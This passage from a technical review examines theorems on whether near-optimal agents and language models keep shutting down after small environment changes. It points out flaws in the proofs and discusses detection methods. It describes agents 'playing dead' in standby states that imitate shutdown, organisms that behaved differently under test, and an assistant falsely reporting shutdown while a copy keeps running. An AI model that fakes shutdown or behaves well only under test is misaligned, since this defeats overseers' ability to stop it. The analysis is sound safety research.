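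*A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes* (2025), by the same authors, drops the need for matching actions by comparing each action with its closest counterpart in the other MDP. This tightens the bounds and suits an agent that will work out the best policy for itself, but it could mislead someone assessing a fixed policy. For example, if an update swapped the effects of "finish" and "idle", the new distance would be zero, but a policy that always chose "finish" would never shut down.

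Tao and colleagues compute distances only between states of different MDPs, instead of first merging the MDPs into one. For two MDPs of equal size, this requires comparing a quarter as many pairs of states. Song and colleagues' algorithm already works this way, so avoiding the merge does not make Gunter and colleagues' distance faster to compute.

Tao and colleagues also give a formula for how many samples are enough to estimate the distance when the transition probabilities are unknown. For MDPs with 20 states, rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, distances can be as large as 10, and the formula gives about 600 million samples for each state and action to estimate the distance to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. The formula is conservative, so fewer samples may be enough in practice. The number grows without limit as γ approaches 1, as do most of their other bounds. This is a serious limitation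 here, because agents that care about the distant future have the most to lose from shutdown. *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) studies metrics without discounting.

### A distance for a known policy

The bisimulation distance is impractical for a language model, which has far too many states and often no known reward function. Gunter and colleagues instead describe each state by an embedding, the list of numbers that one of the model's layers produces for an input, together with facts about the world that the model can't see. The actions are the tokens the model can produce. When a user rewords a request, the embedding moves and the model's output probabilities shift. The world may also respond differently to the same output, which changes the transition probabilities. The on-policy distance adds the two effects:

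½·|S|·b·‖δS‖₁ + ‖δT‖₁

The term ‖δS‖₁ is the sum of the distances that the states' embeddings move. The number b bounds the policy's derivative. If b is 2, moving an embedding by 0.01 changes the probabilities of all tokens by at most 0.02 in total. The factor ½ corrects for double counting in this total, since any probability one token gains is lost by others. The number of states, |S|, appears because Gunter and colleagues bound the change in the probability of reaching each possible next state separately and then add the bounds. The term ‖δT‖₁ is the sum of all changes in transition probabilities over every state, action and next state, including changes that follow actions the policy hardly ever takes.

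In finish-or-idle, with b = 2, moving "working" by 0.01 contributes 0.02. This is exactly the total change in the next-state probabilities if the probability of finishing falls by 0.01, since the chance of reaching "off" falls by 0.01 and the chance of staying in "working" rises by 0.01. In an environment with 1,000 states and the same b, the same movement contributes 10, although the next-state probabilities still can't change by more than 0.02 in total. Replacing ½·|S|·b with b would reduce the first term for any MDP with more than two states. The smaller factor is enough because the action probabilities change by at most b times the movement, and each action only distributes its probability among the next states. Gunter and colleagues don't make this refinement.

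The two distances can rank the same changes differently. Rewarding idling with r leaves the on-policy distance at zero, because a fixed policy acts the same way whatever the rewards are. If "finish" fails 5% of the time, the on-policy distance is 0.1 and the bisimulation distance is about 0.005. The on-policy distance also requires each state to have a known counterpart, so it can't handle a new environment with extra states unless someone first matches them up. Tao and colleagues describe a compromise, a bisimulation distance that averages rewards and transitions over the actions of a given policy. It needs no matching, but it requires the rewards and the full recursion.

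### Agents that learn or see only part of their environment

An MDP can describe an agent that learns if the agent's memory counts as part of the state, but either distance then takes much more computation. If the agent adjusts n 16-bit numbers, every original state becomes 2¹⁶ⁿ states. (Gunter and colleagues write 16ⁿ, which is too low.) Two such numbers multiply the size of the state space by more than four billion.

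If an agent can't observe everything, its beliefs can serve as the states. A robot that doesn't know which of four rooms it is in might consider the first 70% likely and the others 10% each. Beliefs vary continuously, so one has to round them to keep their number finite. With probabilities in steps of 10%, there are 286 possible beliefs about four rooms and about 20 million about twenty rooms. The robot may also be unsure how its environment works, for instance whether a door opens with probability 0.5 or 0.6. One can include a copy of the environment for each possibility and treat the robot as unsure which copy it is in. This works only if the true environment is among the copies.

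*Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012) extends the bisimulation distance to environments with continuous quantities, such as position and speed. Gunter and colleagues expect their results for near-optimal agents to extend to these environments too, but they prove them only for finite MDPs.

"Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents" argues that the increase in states from including an agent's memories and beliefs may be less serious than it looks, since the agent will never reach most of those states and a coarse model is often good enough. The paper acknowledges that proving an agent is near-optimal will probably be extraordinarily difficult when the state space is large. For a language model, test runs can provide an estimate of the shutdown probability without anyone examining every state, but the formula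 for the on-policy distance still includes the number of states, |S|, and a sum over all of them. An assessor who has seen only a sample of conversations would have to estimate or bound the terms for the remaining states.

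## Checking an agent that is close to optimal

The next step is a bound that links the distance between two environments to the agent's safety. Gunter and colleagues prove one for agents that nearly maximise a known reward. Suppose an MDP called M is (N, ε)-safe, so every ε-optimal policy reaches the safe set within N steps on average. Then there is a number δ between 0 and 1, which depends on M, such that another MDP, M′, with the same actions and discount factor, is (N + 1, ε/2)-safe if it meets two conditions:

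- M′ is at a Hausdorff distance of less than δ from M.
- The safe set of M′ is √δ-isolated, meaning that every state outside it is more than √δ away from every state inside it.

Finish-or-idle is (3, 0.1)-safe, so in any M′ that meets the conditions, an agent whose value is within 0.05 of the best will shut down within 4 steps on average. The extra step and the halving of ε are arbitrary. With a smaller δ, the result also holds for N + 0.01 steps and 0.99ε, or for values even closer to N and ε.

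Because δ is below 1, √δ is larger than δ. If δ is 0.0001, M′ can differ from M by at most 0.0001, but its safe set must be at least 0.01 away from everything else.

### How the proof works

The proof begins by merging bisimilar states of M, so that a kitchen with blue walls and the same kitchen with white walls become one state. Merging doesn't affect the rewards or the chance of moving from one group of states to another. A policy that acts the same way in both kitchens takes as long to shut down after the merge as it did before.

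Gunter and colleagues then choose δ to be less than half the distance between any two of the remaining states. Every state of M′ lies within δ of one of these states, because the Hausdorff distance is less than δ. It can't lie within δ of two of them, because those two would then be less than 2δ apart. Each state of M′ therefore has exactly one counterpart.

This matching limits how much any transition probability can change. Suppose an agent in the corridor has a 30% chance of reaching the kitchen in M, and that its chance in M′ is higher by x. If the probabilities are sand, an amount x has to move between the kitchen and some state that doesn't match it. Such states are more than √δ away, so moving the sand costs more than x√δ. But the two versions of the corridor are less than δ apart, and their distance includes the cost of moving the sand, so the cost can't be much more than δ. It follows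 that x is at most about √δ. With δ = 0.0001, for example, no transition probability can change by more than about 0.01. (The exact limit is √δ/c_T, because the distance formula multiplies the cost by c_T. The paper leaves out this division, which doesn't affect the theorem.)

The last part of the argument bounds the average time to shutdown, which depends on the probability that the agent is still running after each time step. These probabilities come from multiplying transition probabilities, so if the transitions change little enough, the average changes by at most one step. If δ is small enough, an agent that is ε/2-optimal in M′ is also ε-optimal in M under the same policy. Every ε-optimal agent in M reaches the safe set of M within N steps on average, so the agent in M′ reaches the safe set of M′ within N + 1 steps on average.

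This argument can fail when a policy acts differently in bisimilar states. The paper copies the action from the slowest state to the others and claims that the policy remains ε-optimal, which is not always true. Suppose we split the "working" state of finish-or-idle into "morning" and "afternoon", and idling moves the agent from one to the other. A policy that idles in the morning and finishes in the afternoon is worth at least 0.9 from either state, so it is 0.15-optimal. If we copy the morning's action to the afternoon, the agent idles forever and gets nothing. The theorem may still be true, but it needs a different proof for policies of this kind.

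The proof also assumes that each state of M′ is more than √δ away from every state except its counterpart, but the theorem requires this only for the safe set. The assumption fails if one state of M becomes two nearly identical states in M′, which happens in the paper's illustration of a small change. One could fix this by comparing the probabilities of moving into groups of similar states instead of single states.

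Finally, the theorem assumes that the safe set of M′ corresponds to the safe set of M. The distance depends on rewards and transitions, not on which states an assessor has classed as safe. An MDP with no safe states would meet the isolation condition because it would have nothing to isolate. An assessor therefore has to check separately that the new environment still contains a real shutdown state.

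### How much change the theorem allows

The theorem guarantees that a suitable δ exists but doesn't give its value, which depends on several features of M, including how similar its states are to each other, even states that have nothing to do with shutdown. Suppose a model of the cleaning robot records its battery level in steps of 10%. If we record it in steps of 1% instead, neighbouring states become more alike, so the proof requires a smaller δ, although the robot and the office haven't changed.

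How long agents take to shut down also matters. If an agent has a 50% chance of still running after each step, it takes 2 steps on average, and raising that chance by one percentage point raises the average to 2.04. If the chance is 98%, the agent takes 50 steps on average, and the same increase doubles the average to 100. Environments where agents do long tasks before shutting down therefore allow only much smaller changes.

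Gunter and colleagues say only that δ must be small enough, but for the last step of the proof we can calculate a value that is sufficient. Let T be the longest average time to shutdown of any ε-optimal policy in M, and let n be the number of states outside the safe set. If no transition probability changes by more than x, the new average time is at most

T/(1 − nxT)

as long as nxT is below 1. This is no more than T + 1 when x is at most 1/(nT(T + 1)). With 100 states outside the safe set and T = 50, x can be at most 1/255,000. Since x is about √δ, δ can be about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹. A larger δ might also work, but this method can't show that it does.

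The proof's other unspecified limit concerns the value a policy keeps when it moves between MDPs. The bound from Tao and colleagues is too loose to help. Under it, a policy that loses 0.05 in M′ could lose 19 times as much, 0.95, in M, even if the two MDPs were identical. The proof needs the loss to stay below 0.1.

Suppose idling in finish-or-idle gives a reward of r per step, which puts the new version at a distance of r from the original. For small r, "working" and "off" are still 0.1 apart, so isolation requires √δ < 0.1, which means δ < 0.01. The theorem therefore can't cover any r above about 0.01. The other limits we can calculate are looser. Matching the states requires δ < 0.05, and the limit on time requires δ to be below about 0.02.

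Idling forever is worth 10r, so it becomes the best policy only when r is above 0.1, ten times the largest value the theorem could cover. The guarantee that every 0.05-optimal policy finishes within 4 steps on average fails at a slightly lower r, about 0.078. At r = 0.01, the slowest of these policies takes about 1.6 steps on average.

The size of this gap depends partly on the scale of the rewards. Dividing every reward by ten gives the agent no reason to act differently, but it leaves "working" and "off" only 0.01 apart, so isolation requires δ below 0.0001. In the original units, the theorem then covers r only up to 0.001, while idling still becomes the best policy at 0.1.

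### Playing dead

The isolation condition exists because some states closely resemble shutdown but the agent can leave them. Gunter and colleagues call moving to such a state "playing dead". For example, suppose we add a state called "standby" to finish-or-idle. If the agent idles in standby, it gets a reward of 0.001 and has a 0.1% chance of returning to "working". Any other action gives no reward and leaves it in standby. An agent that always idles there stays for 1,000 steps on average.

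The paper's formula puts standby less than 0.01 away from "off". The exact distance d is even smaller. It satisfies

d = 0.1 × 0.001 + 0.9 × (0.999d + 0.001 × 0.1)

so d is about 0.0019. Standby differs from "off" mainly in what happens once the agent leaves, and by then the difference counts for very little. After 100 steps, the repeated factor of 0.9 has reduced its weight to about 0.00003, and the agent will probably still be in standby.

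Standby has a small value W to the agent, because of its small reward and the chance to work again:

W = 0.001 + 0.9 × (0.999W + 0.001 × 1)

This gives W = 0.019, compared with 0 for "off".

In the paper's construction, every action that used to lead to "off" leads to the imitation instead. The new MDP can be as close to the old one as we like, but no nearly optimal policy ever reaches the safe set. This proves that the theorem needs the isolation condition. But it is little evidence of what an agent would choose, because the construction removes every route to "off", so no policy can reach it.

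Giving the agent a choice is more telling. Suppose the original finish-or-idle has a third action, "suspend", which, like "finish", gives a reward of 1 and leads to "off". In the new version, "finish" still leads to "off", but "suspend" leads to standby. The two versions are only about 0.0019 apart. In the new version, finishing is worth 1 and suspending is worth 1 + 0.9 × 0.019, or about 1.017, so an optimal agent will always suspend. It will return to "working" roughly 1,000 steps later and suspend again, and it will never enter "off".

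If we reduce the reward and the chance of escape, the advantage of suspending shrinks but never disappears, so an exact optimiser will always suspend. The best policy is ε-optimal for every ε, so the new MDP isn't (N, ε)-safe for any N or ε.

Both actions are within 0.02 of the best value, so an assessor who knows only that an agent is 0.02-optimal can't tell which one it will choose. If the agent tosses a coin each time, it will eventually reach "off", but only after about 1,000 steps on average. With a reward and an escape chance of one in a million, suspending is better by only 0.000017. An agent that estimates values with ordinary errors would probably not detect such a small difference, and its choice would depend on habits from training. The counterexample therefore applies most strongly to the idealised agents that the theorem was meant to cover.

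### Digital organisms that stopped replicating during tests

Gunter and colleagues compare playing dead to an incident in a study of digital evolution, in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) describe the incident in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop his organisms from evolving to replicate faster, so that he could study how they coped with high mutation rates. After each mutation, the system paused to measure how quickly the new organism copied itself in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent.

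Replication rates stayed constant for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always gave the organisms the same inputs. Mutants that stopped replicating when they received those inputs passed the test and then replicated quickly in the main environment.

He changed the test so that its inputs came from the same random distribution as those in the main environment. This helped, but replication rates kept rising because some organisms now behaved randomly. Certain tasks made an organism replicate faster, and an organism that did such a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. It could then replicate faster in the main environment about half the time. He finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent in the main environment and removing any organism as soon as it replicated faster than its ancestors.

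*Treacherous turns in the wild* (Muehlhauser, 2021) presents this as a real instance of a system that behaves well under test and differently afterwards. Muehlhauser was responding to people who had told him this was unrealistic even for a machine far more capable than any existing AI. Selection alone produced the behaviour, so it doesn't require planning or intelligence. The case matches the standby example only loosely, because the original organisms stopped when they received particular inputs, whereas the agent in finish-or-idle goes to standby whether or not anyone is testing it. Making the test resemble real use removed the organisms' first way of passing, but Ofria still had to monitor the main environment.

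### Looking for near-copies of shutdown

To apply the theorem, a tester has to show that no state outside the safe set is within √δ of it. Near-copies of shutdown are easy to imagine in ordinary computing, such as a suspended virtual machine that another program can resume, or a stopped process that a supervisor program restarts automatically.

If the tester has a full model of the environment, quick checks can rule out most states before the tester calculates any distances. Every action in "off" gives zero reward, so if a state is at distance x from "off", its highest immediate reward and its best attainable value are both at most x/c_R. With c_R = 0.1 and a search radius of 0.01, the tester can rule out any state where either number exceeds 0.1. This excludes "working", where finishing gives a reward of 1, but not standby. The tester can then examine the remaining states for ways out.

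Without a full model, the tester has to estimate distances from samples. *MICo* (Castro et al., 2021) notes that sample-based methods for approximating the bisimulation distance are generally biased, meaning that their errors don't average out to zero. If the estimates tend to be too high, the tester could miss a near-copy. Watching the agent after it appears to shut down is simpler but slow. If the chance of escape is 0.1% per step, the tester has a 63% chance of seeing an escape within 1,000 steps and needs about 3,000 steps for a 95% chance. If the chance per step is one in a million, a 95% chance takes about three million steps. These figures assume that the agent tries to leave while the tester is watching.

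A distance without discounting would separate standby from "off" much more clearly. *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2026) studies such a distance for labelled Markov chains, which are environments where the policy is already fixed and each state has a label describing it. The distance between two states is the smallest probability, over all ways of running them side by side, that they ever reach states with different labels. If we label both "off" and standby "inactive", then for an agent that always idles in standby, the distance between them is zero if it has no chance of escape and 1 if it has any chance, however small, because it is then certain to leave eventually.

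However, this distance can jump. In one of their examples, two states are 0.05 apart, and an arbitrarily small change in the transition probabilities can raise this to 1. A tester who never sees an escape from standby might estimate its probability as zero and conclude that standby is as good as "off". *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same group, gave a sufficient condition for two states at distance zero to stay close after small changes, which is that they can be run side by side so that they end up in the same state with probability 1. The 2026 paper proves that this condition is also necessary. It also gives a polynomial-time algorithm that finds every pair of states whose distance could jump, including pairs not at distance zero. In Fatmi and colleagues' experiments, the algorithm added little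 to the computation needed to calculate the distances.

A tester could use the algorithm to find suspicious states. A "powering down" state that always leads to "off" would pass, because both states end up in the same place. The algorithm would flag a second inactive state that never leads to "off", even if the tester had never seen the agent leave it. The method needs a model of the environment. It also covers only one policy at a time, so the tester should run it again for a policy that tries to leave every inactive state.

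Labels could also make the theorem easier to use. If a tester added a large fixed amount to the distance between any safe state and any unsafe one, the safe set would always be isolated, and adding a near-copy would make the new environment visibly distant from the old one. Gunter and colleagues say their results extend to other distances that limit differences in rewards and transitions in the same way, as this one would. To label standby correctly, the tester would still have to discover that the agent can leave it.

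### Knowing what the agent is optimising

The theorem is about agents that are near-optimal in the new environment, so showing that an agent was near-optimal in the old one isn't enough. Suppose an agent is within 0.001 of the best value in finish-or-idle. With the weights used here, the bound from Tao and colleagues limits its loss in a new MDP to at most 200 times the distance plus 0.019. This guarantees that the agent is 0.05-optimal there only if the distance is below about 0.00016, a much stricter limit than isolation imposes. An agent that keeps learning in the new environment might become near-optimal over a much wider range of distances, but nobody could guarantee that in advance.

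An assessor must also know the reward function that the agent is near-optimal for. Small errors are acceptable because the bisimulation distance includes differences in reward. If the assessor assumes that idling earns the agent no reward when it actually earns 0.001 per step, the true MDP is 0.001 away from the assumed one, and the theorem may still apply. Larger errors can make the calculation meaningless, and goal misgeneralisation can produce them without any visible sign during training.

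For example, suppose an agent learns finish-or-idle on a computer that receives no messages. Training gives it a reward of 1 for finishing, but the agent also comes to value each new message at 0.2. This makes no difference in training, where it finishes at once. In real use, a message arrives on every step that the agent idles. Messages don't affect the intended reward, so the assessor calculates a distance of zero between training and use. Under the reward the agent actually pursues, the distance is 0.2. The agent values idling forever at 2 and finishing at 1, so it never shuts down.

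Researchers have observed this kind of failure, though not with shutdown, in cases such as the agent that collected keys and ignored the chests. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to features of the environment that correlate with reward throughout training but not afterwards. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add that the agent must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting, which separates the problem from incompetence. They also argue that a correct specification isn't enough to give an agent the correct goal, so an assessor who takes the reward function from the training code may have one that the agent isn't pursuing.

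One could instead try to infer the agent's goal from its behaviour or its training history. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes. Most of the agents first learned to pursue one object and then another. Brown and Young then put the agents in mazes with two objects at a time, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which object each agent reached first. They used these results to give each object a score for each agent. In about 90% of cases, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often from a pair left out of the scoring. The agents thus had fairly consistent preferences even in situations they had not been trained on.

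Agents still valued features of the first object after training on the second, and when the two objects shared a feature, reversing the order of training could change the final preferences considerably. Someone who knew only the last reward function would therefore have misjudged what many of these agents were pursuing. Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its whole training history with good accuracy.

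This gives some hope that assessors could work out what an agent has learned to pursue, but the mazes are far simpler than the settings where developers use advanced agents. The theorem also requires more than a ranking of the agent's goals. In finish-or-idle, the best policy depends on whether the agent values a step of idling more than a tenth as much as finishing. An assessor would need to measure such ratios, including for things the agent never encountered in training.

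## Checking a fixed policy such as a language model

An assessor who can run the agent doesn't need to know what it is optimising. Gunter and colleagues prove a second theorem for this case. It limits how far a fixed policy's probability of reaching shutdown can fall when the environment changes slightly, whether or not the policy is near-optimal. Their main example of such a policy is a language model.

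### Turning a language model into a policy

In the construction behind the on-policy distance, each state is an embedding of the text so far plus facts unavailable to the model, and each action is a token. The policy is the model, so if the model has a 30% chance of continuing a text with "stop", the policy has a 30% chance of taking the action "stop" in the corresponding state.

Gunter and colleagues consider a middle layer a natural source for the embedding because it can contain information that never reaches the output. Suppose a user asks an assistant to delete temporary files and then end its process. The text contains the request and everything the assistant has written or received since. The hidden facts include whether the process is still running. The assistant could write that it has shut down while a copy of it runs on another machine, so the safe set has to depend on the hidden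 facts as well as the text.

A language model assigns the same token probabilities in two states that have the same embedding, even if the hidden facts differ. It therefore can't follow one rule in tests and another in real use if it receives exactly the same text in both.

The transition probabilities determine which text the model receives next. In the middle of a sentence, that text is the previous text plus the token the model just chose. After the model sends a message or runs a command, a person or program supplies the reply. Memory, tools and other software around the model are also part of the transitions. If a developer connects the model to a new tool, the policy stays the same but some actions lead to different results.

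Gunter and colleagues expect a model inside such software to be more dangerous than one that only writes text. A plain language model may imitate a character who seeks power, but the character can usually gain that power within the story. A system that learns from real rewards and uses a language model to plan has to succeed in the real world.

### How fast the shutdown probability can fall

A tiny change can make the shutdown probability jump from 0 to 1, as in the example of the random power cut, but it can't cause a sudden drop. The theorem limits how much the probability can fall:

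loss in shutdown probability < distance × 1/(1 − λ) × (1 + 1/(1 − λ)) × number of safe states

The theorem uses the on-policy distance, which adds the effects of moved embeddings to those of changed transitions. The limit holds only for small enough changes, and the theorem doesn't specify how small they must be.

The number λ describes how slowly the agent settles. It is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of one-step transition probabilities between the states outside the safe set from which the agent can still reach shutdown. In the long run, the probability that the agent is still in one of these states is multiplied by about λ at each step. If there is only one such state, λ is the probability of staying in it.

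We can test the limit on a version of finish-or-idle that has a single action and a third state, "escaped", which the agent can never leave. On each step the agent shuts down, stays in "working" or escapes. The table compares a fast agent with a slow one, before and after a change that, on each step, shifts 0.01 of probability from shutting down to escaping. The agents and the arithmetic are not from Gunter and colleagues.

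| | Fast agent | Slow agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of shutting down, per step | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Chance of staying in "working" (λ) | 0.49 | 0.949 |
| Chance of escaping, per step | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Shutdown probability before the change | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| Shutdown probability after the change | 96.1% | 78.4% |
| Actual loss | 0.020 | 0.196 |
| Loss the theorem allows | 0.116 | 8.1 |

Both agents start with the same shutdown probability because each is fifty times as likely to shut down as to escape. A tester who counted only shutdowns couldn't tell them apart. But the slow agent takes about 20 steps to shut down or escape, compared with about 2 for the fast one, and the change can divert it on each of those steps, so its shutdown probability falls by ten times as much.

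The distance is 0.02, because one probability falls by 0.01 and another rises by 0.01. For the fast agent, the theorem's bound on the loss is about six times the actual loss, but it still guarantees a shutdown probability of at least 86% if the change is small enough for the theorem to apply. For the slow agent, the bound is 8.1, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't fall by more than 1. To guarantee that the slow agent's shutdown probability falls by no more than 0.02, the distance would have to be below about 0.00005.

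The last factor in the formula, the number of safe states, can make the limit even looser. Suppose an assessor replaces "off" with 1,000 states that record the minute the agent shut down. The limit becomes 1,000 times as large, although the agent behaves as before.

Changes in the mix of starting states are easier to handle. If an agent shuts down in 99% of coding tasks and 90% of web searches, and coding makes up nine-tenths of the tests, it shuts down in 98.1% of them. If customers use it equally for both, the figure is 94.5%. The loss can never exceed the share of starting probability that moves, which is 40% here. (Gunter and colleagues also give a limit based on the Euclidean length of the change, but it is too low when the change is spread over many states.)

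### A gap in the proof

Gunter and colleagues write the shutdown probability as the sum of the probabilities of entering the safe set at each step. They then calculate how this sum changes when the matrix of transition probabilities changes slightly. Two parts of the calculation are valid for ordinary numbers but not for matrices in general.

The first treats the largest eigenvalue, λ, as a limit on the size of a matrix. Suppose an agent goes through 100 stages once each, in order, and shuts down after the last. Every eigenvalue of its matrix is 0, so 1/(1 − λ) is 1. The proof uses this number to limit the size of another matrix, but the first-stage row of that matrix adds up to the average number of steps before the agent settles, which is 100.

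The proof also rearranges products as if the order of multiplication made no difference. With matrices, a different order usually gives a different result.

A different argument, not from Gunter and colleagues, closes the gap by counting visits. If the agent spends its first t steps in the old environment and all later steps in the new one, then at t = 0 it is in the new environment throughout. As t grows, its shutdown probability approaches the one it had in the old environment. Increasing t by one moves a single step from the new environment to the old one.

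If the agent is in state s at that step, the replacement affects its shutdown probability by at most m(s), the share of the next-state probability that differs between the two environments. The worst possibility is that this whole share moves from states where shutdown is certain to states where it is impossible. Adding up the steps gives

loss ≤ sum over all states s of n(s) × m(s)

where n(s) is the average number of visits to s in the old environment. The sum includes only states from which the agent could reach shutdown in the old environment, since in any other state it had nothing to lose.

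In the example, the fast agent visits "working" 1/0.51 times on average and the slow one 1/0.051 times. With m = 0.01, the formula gives the exact losses, 0.020 and 0.196.

The formula also leads back to λ. Suppose the agent, having visited a state, returns to it with probability f. The average number of visits is then at most 1/(1 − f). If every return takes one step, the agent has at least a chance f of still being unsettled after each step, so λ is at least f. If returns take longer, the agent stays unsettled for longer and λ is higher still. The average number of visits to any one state is therefore at most 1/(1 − λ). Since m(s) is half the total change in the probabilities at s,

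loss ≤ total change in transition probabilities / (2(1 − λ))

This limit is always lower than the one in the theorem, so the theorem's conclusion is correct even though its proof doesn't establish it. The new limit also applies to changes of any size and doesn't depend on the number of safe states. For the slow agent, it is 1/41 of the theorem's limit.

The agent with 100 stages shows why λ = 0 causes no trouble here. If 0.001 of the probability moves to "escaped" at every stage, the total change is 0.2, so the limit on the loss is 0.1, and the true loss is 0.095. The total change, rather than λ, now reflects the agent's slowness because it includes all 100 stages.

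Using visits also shows which changes matter. *Sharp entrywise perturbation bounds for Markov chains* (2014) makes a similar point about the long-run share of time a system spends in each state, which can be extremely sensitive to some transition probabilities and insensitive to others. A bound that multiplies the total change by a single number can't reflect these differences.

### Estimating the limit from test runs

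For a language model, the on-policy distance is usually too large for the theorem to be informative. With 1,000 states, a derivative bound of 1 and embeddings that move by 0.1 in total, the distance is ½ × 1,000 × 1 × 0.1 = 50. Even if the model settled as quickly as the fast agent, the theorem would allow a loss of about 290.

Much of this comes from the factor for the number of states, which is larger than necessary. Without it, the total change in the probabilities is at most 0.1, and the limit based on λ is 0.1/(2 × 0.51), so the agent could lose at most about 9.8 percentage points.

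A real model has far more than 1,000 states. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token replies, and each leads to a different text.

Counting visits to states avoids this problem. If the state includes the whole conversation, every new token makes it longer, so the model never visits the same state twice. The number n(s) is then the probability of reaching s, and a tester can estimate the limit by sampling. The tester records conversations from the original tests and replaces each input with its counterpart from the new setting, such as a reworded request. At every token, the tester calculates what share of the model's probability has moved to other tokens. Adding up these shares within each conversation and averaging the totals gives the part of the limit due to the model. The tester then adds any change in how the environment responds.

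This method doesn't need the policy's largest gradient, and rare states have little effect on the result. If the model reaches a certain kind of conversation once in 10,000 runs, what happens there can reduce the shutdown probability by at most 0.0001.

Long conversations are a problem, though. If each of 1,000 tokens has an average shift of 0.0001, the limit is 10 percentage points. Keeping it to 2 points would require an average shift of at most 0.00002.

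The limit is also pessimistic, because it is calculated as if every shift were a move from certain shutdown to certain escape. Rewording a request might make the model write "finished" instead of "done" without making it less likely to stop. A tester could find out which shifts matter by running the model from each alternative token, but it would be simpler to run the agent in the new setting and count how often it shuts down. The limit is most useful where testers can compare inputs but can't safely let the agent act.

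### How sharply transformers respond to small changes

The replay method covers only inputs that a tester has tried. To cover all inputs within a certain distance of those, the tester needs b, a limit on how fast the token probabilities change as an embedding moves. Most language models are transformers, networks built around self-attention, which lets each token draw on information from others. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) notes that self-attention has no such limit if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. In practice, the set of possible inputs is finite, so a limit exists.

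Finding that limit is harder. Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Fitting Is Not Enough* that computing the largest gradient exactly is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently for every large network. Gunter and colleagues, however, claim that one can compute it efficiently from the network's description. The theorem would also work with an overestimate, such as the product of limits for each layer, but that product can be enormous.

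In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with 145 million parameters while limiting such a product. Their model with a limit below 10 reached 21% accuracy on internet text, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model, they had to raise the limit to 10²⁶⁴. With b that large, moving an embedding by any amount a computer could measure would make the guarantee worthless. The model was probably much less sensitive than this limit allows, since its largest activation on a batch of 393,000 tokens was only 160.

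Longer texts make the guaranteed limit worse. According to *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026), self-attention has a limit that grows with the square root of the text's length, provided its inputs are bounded. Quadrupling the length therefore doubles the limit for one layer. Over 32 layers, the product of the layers' limits could grow by a factor of up to 2³², or about four billion.

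A language model's last step, softmax, turns its scores for the tokens into probabilities. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that the probabilities change by at most half as much as the scores. If a small change in the input causes a large change in the probabilities, that sensitivity must therefore arise earlier in the network.

Values measured on real models are much smaller than the guaranteed limits, but they don't all measure the same thing. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) examined how Llama-3.1-8B responds to the prompt "The capital of France is". When they moved the embedding in the most sensitive direction, the model's final hidden state, from which it calculates its token scores, moved about 615 times as far. In the least sensitive of the 4,096 directions, the hidden state should hardly move, so we can't infer much about a typical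 response from the largest one.

Xu and colleagues measured the gradient of LLaMA-2-7B's prediction error with respect to each token's embedding. The gradient was below 0.02 for nearly all tokens but much larger for a very small number. The theorem would have to use the largest gradient, whereas the sum over visits gives rare large gradients little weight.

*Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026) found a similar pattern with random changes to the embeddings. Most tokens in a response had low sensitivity, and a few had high sensitivity. The highly sensitive tokens may be more likely to carry information from earlier steps of reasoning. A token that decides whether the agent stops could well be among them, and a shift of 0.1 at that token would count as much as shifts of 0.0001 at a thousand others.

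Gradients can also change when developers compress a model to make it cheaper to run. Xu and colleagues found that storing each weight of LLaMA-2-7B in 3 bits instead of 16 noticeably increased the gradients, even though the error from compression was still small. An assessor should therefore test the version that customers will use.

Small changes matter most when a model always picks the token with the highest score. Islam and colleagues adjusted an embedding until the top two tokens were nearly tied, then moved it by up to 10⁻⁸ in each of two directions. Because of rounding errors, the top token differed between about 16% of pairs of neighbouring points on their grid. A policy that always picks the top token switches actions abruptly at a tie, so it has no bounded derivative and the theorem doesn't cover it. If the model instead samples tokens according to their probabilities, two nearly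 tied tokens remain nearly equally likely after the change.

The difference between one conversation and the average over many also matters for interpreting experiments on chaotic behaviour. *Chaos in reason* (2026) describes what happens after a small change to a model's internal state. At first, the original and altered runs produce identical tokens, and the distance between their hidden states may even shrink. Then the runs diverge in sudden jumps. Two conversations can diverge completely in this way without the agent becoming any less likely to shut down on average, for instance if both lines of reasoning usually end with the agent stopping.

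*Entropy-informed Decoding* (2026) provides some evidence that probabilities change more smoothly than individual conversations. It reports an experiment that made small changes to the embeddings of mathematics, science and programming problems, then compared the shift in next-token probabilities with the change in the log-likelihood of a fixed continuation. In 95% of cases, the change in log-likelihood was at most about 1.5 times the shift in next-token probabilities. A shift of 0.01 would therefore usually change the continuation's probability by at most about 1.5% of its value. The experiment didn't involve agents or shutdown.

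Developers could also build models with a known limit on how much the output changes when the input changes. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) presents a transformer whose output moves no further than the query does when the rest of the context stays fixed, and the limit for changes in the context is also finite. The paper proves that such transformers can approximate any function with the same limit on its response to the query, but this doesn't show that they could match ordinary language models. Results from Newhouse and colleagues suggest that a low limit may greatly reduce accuracy.

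### When embeddings separate tests from real use

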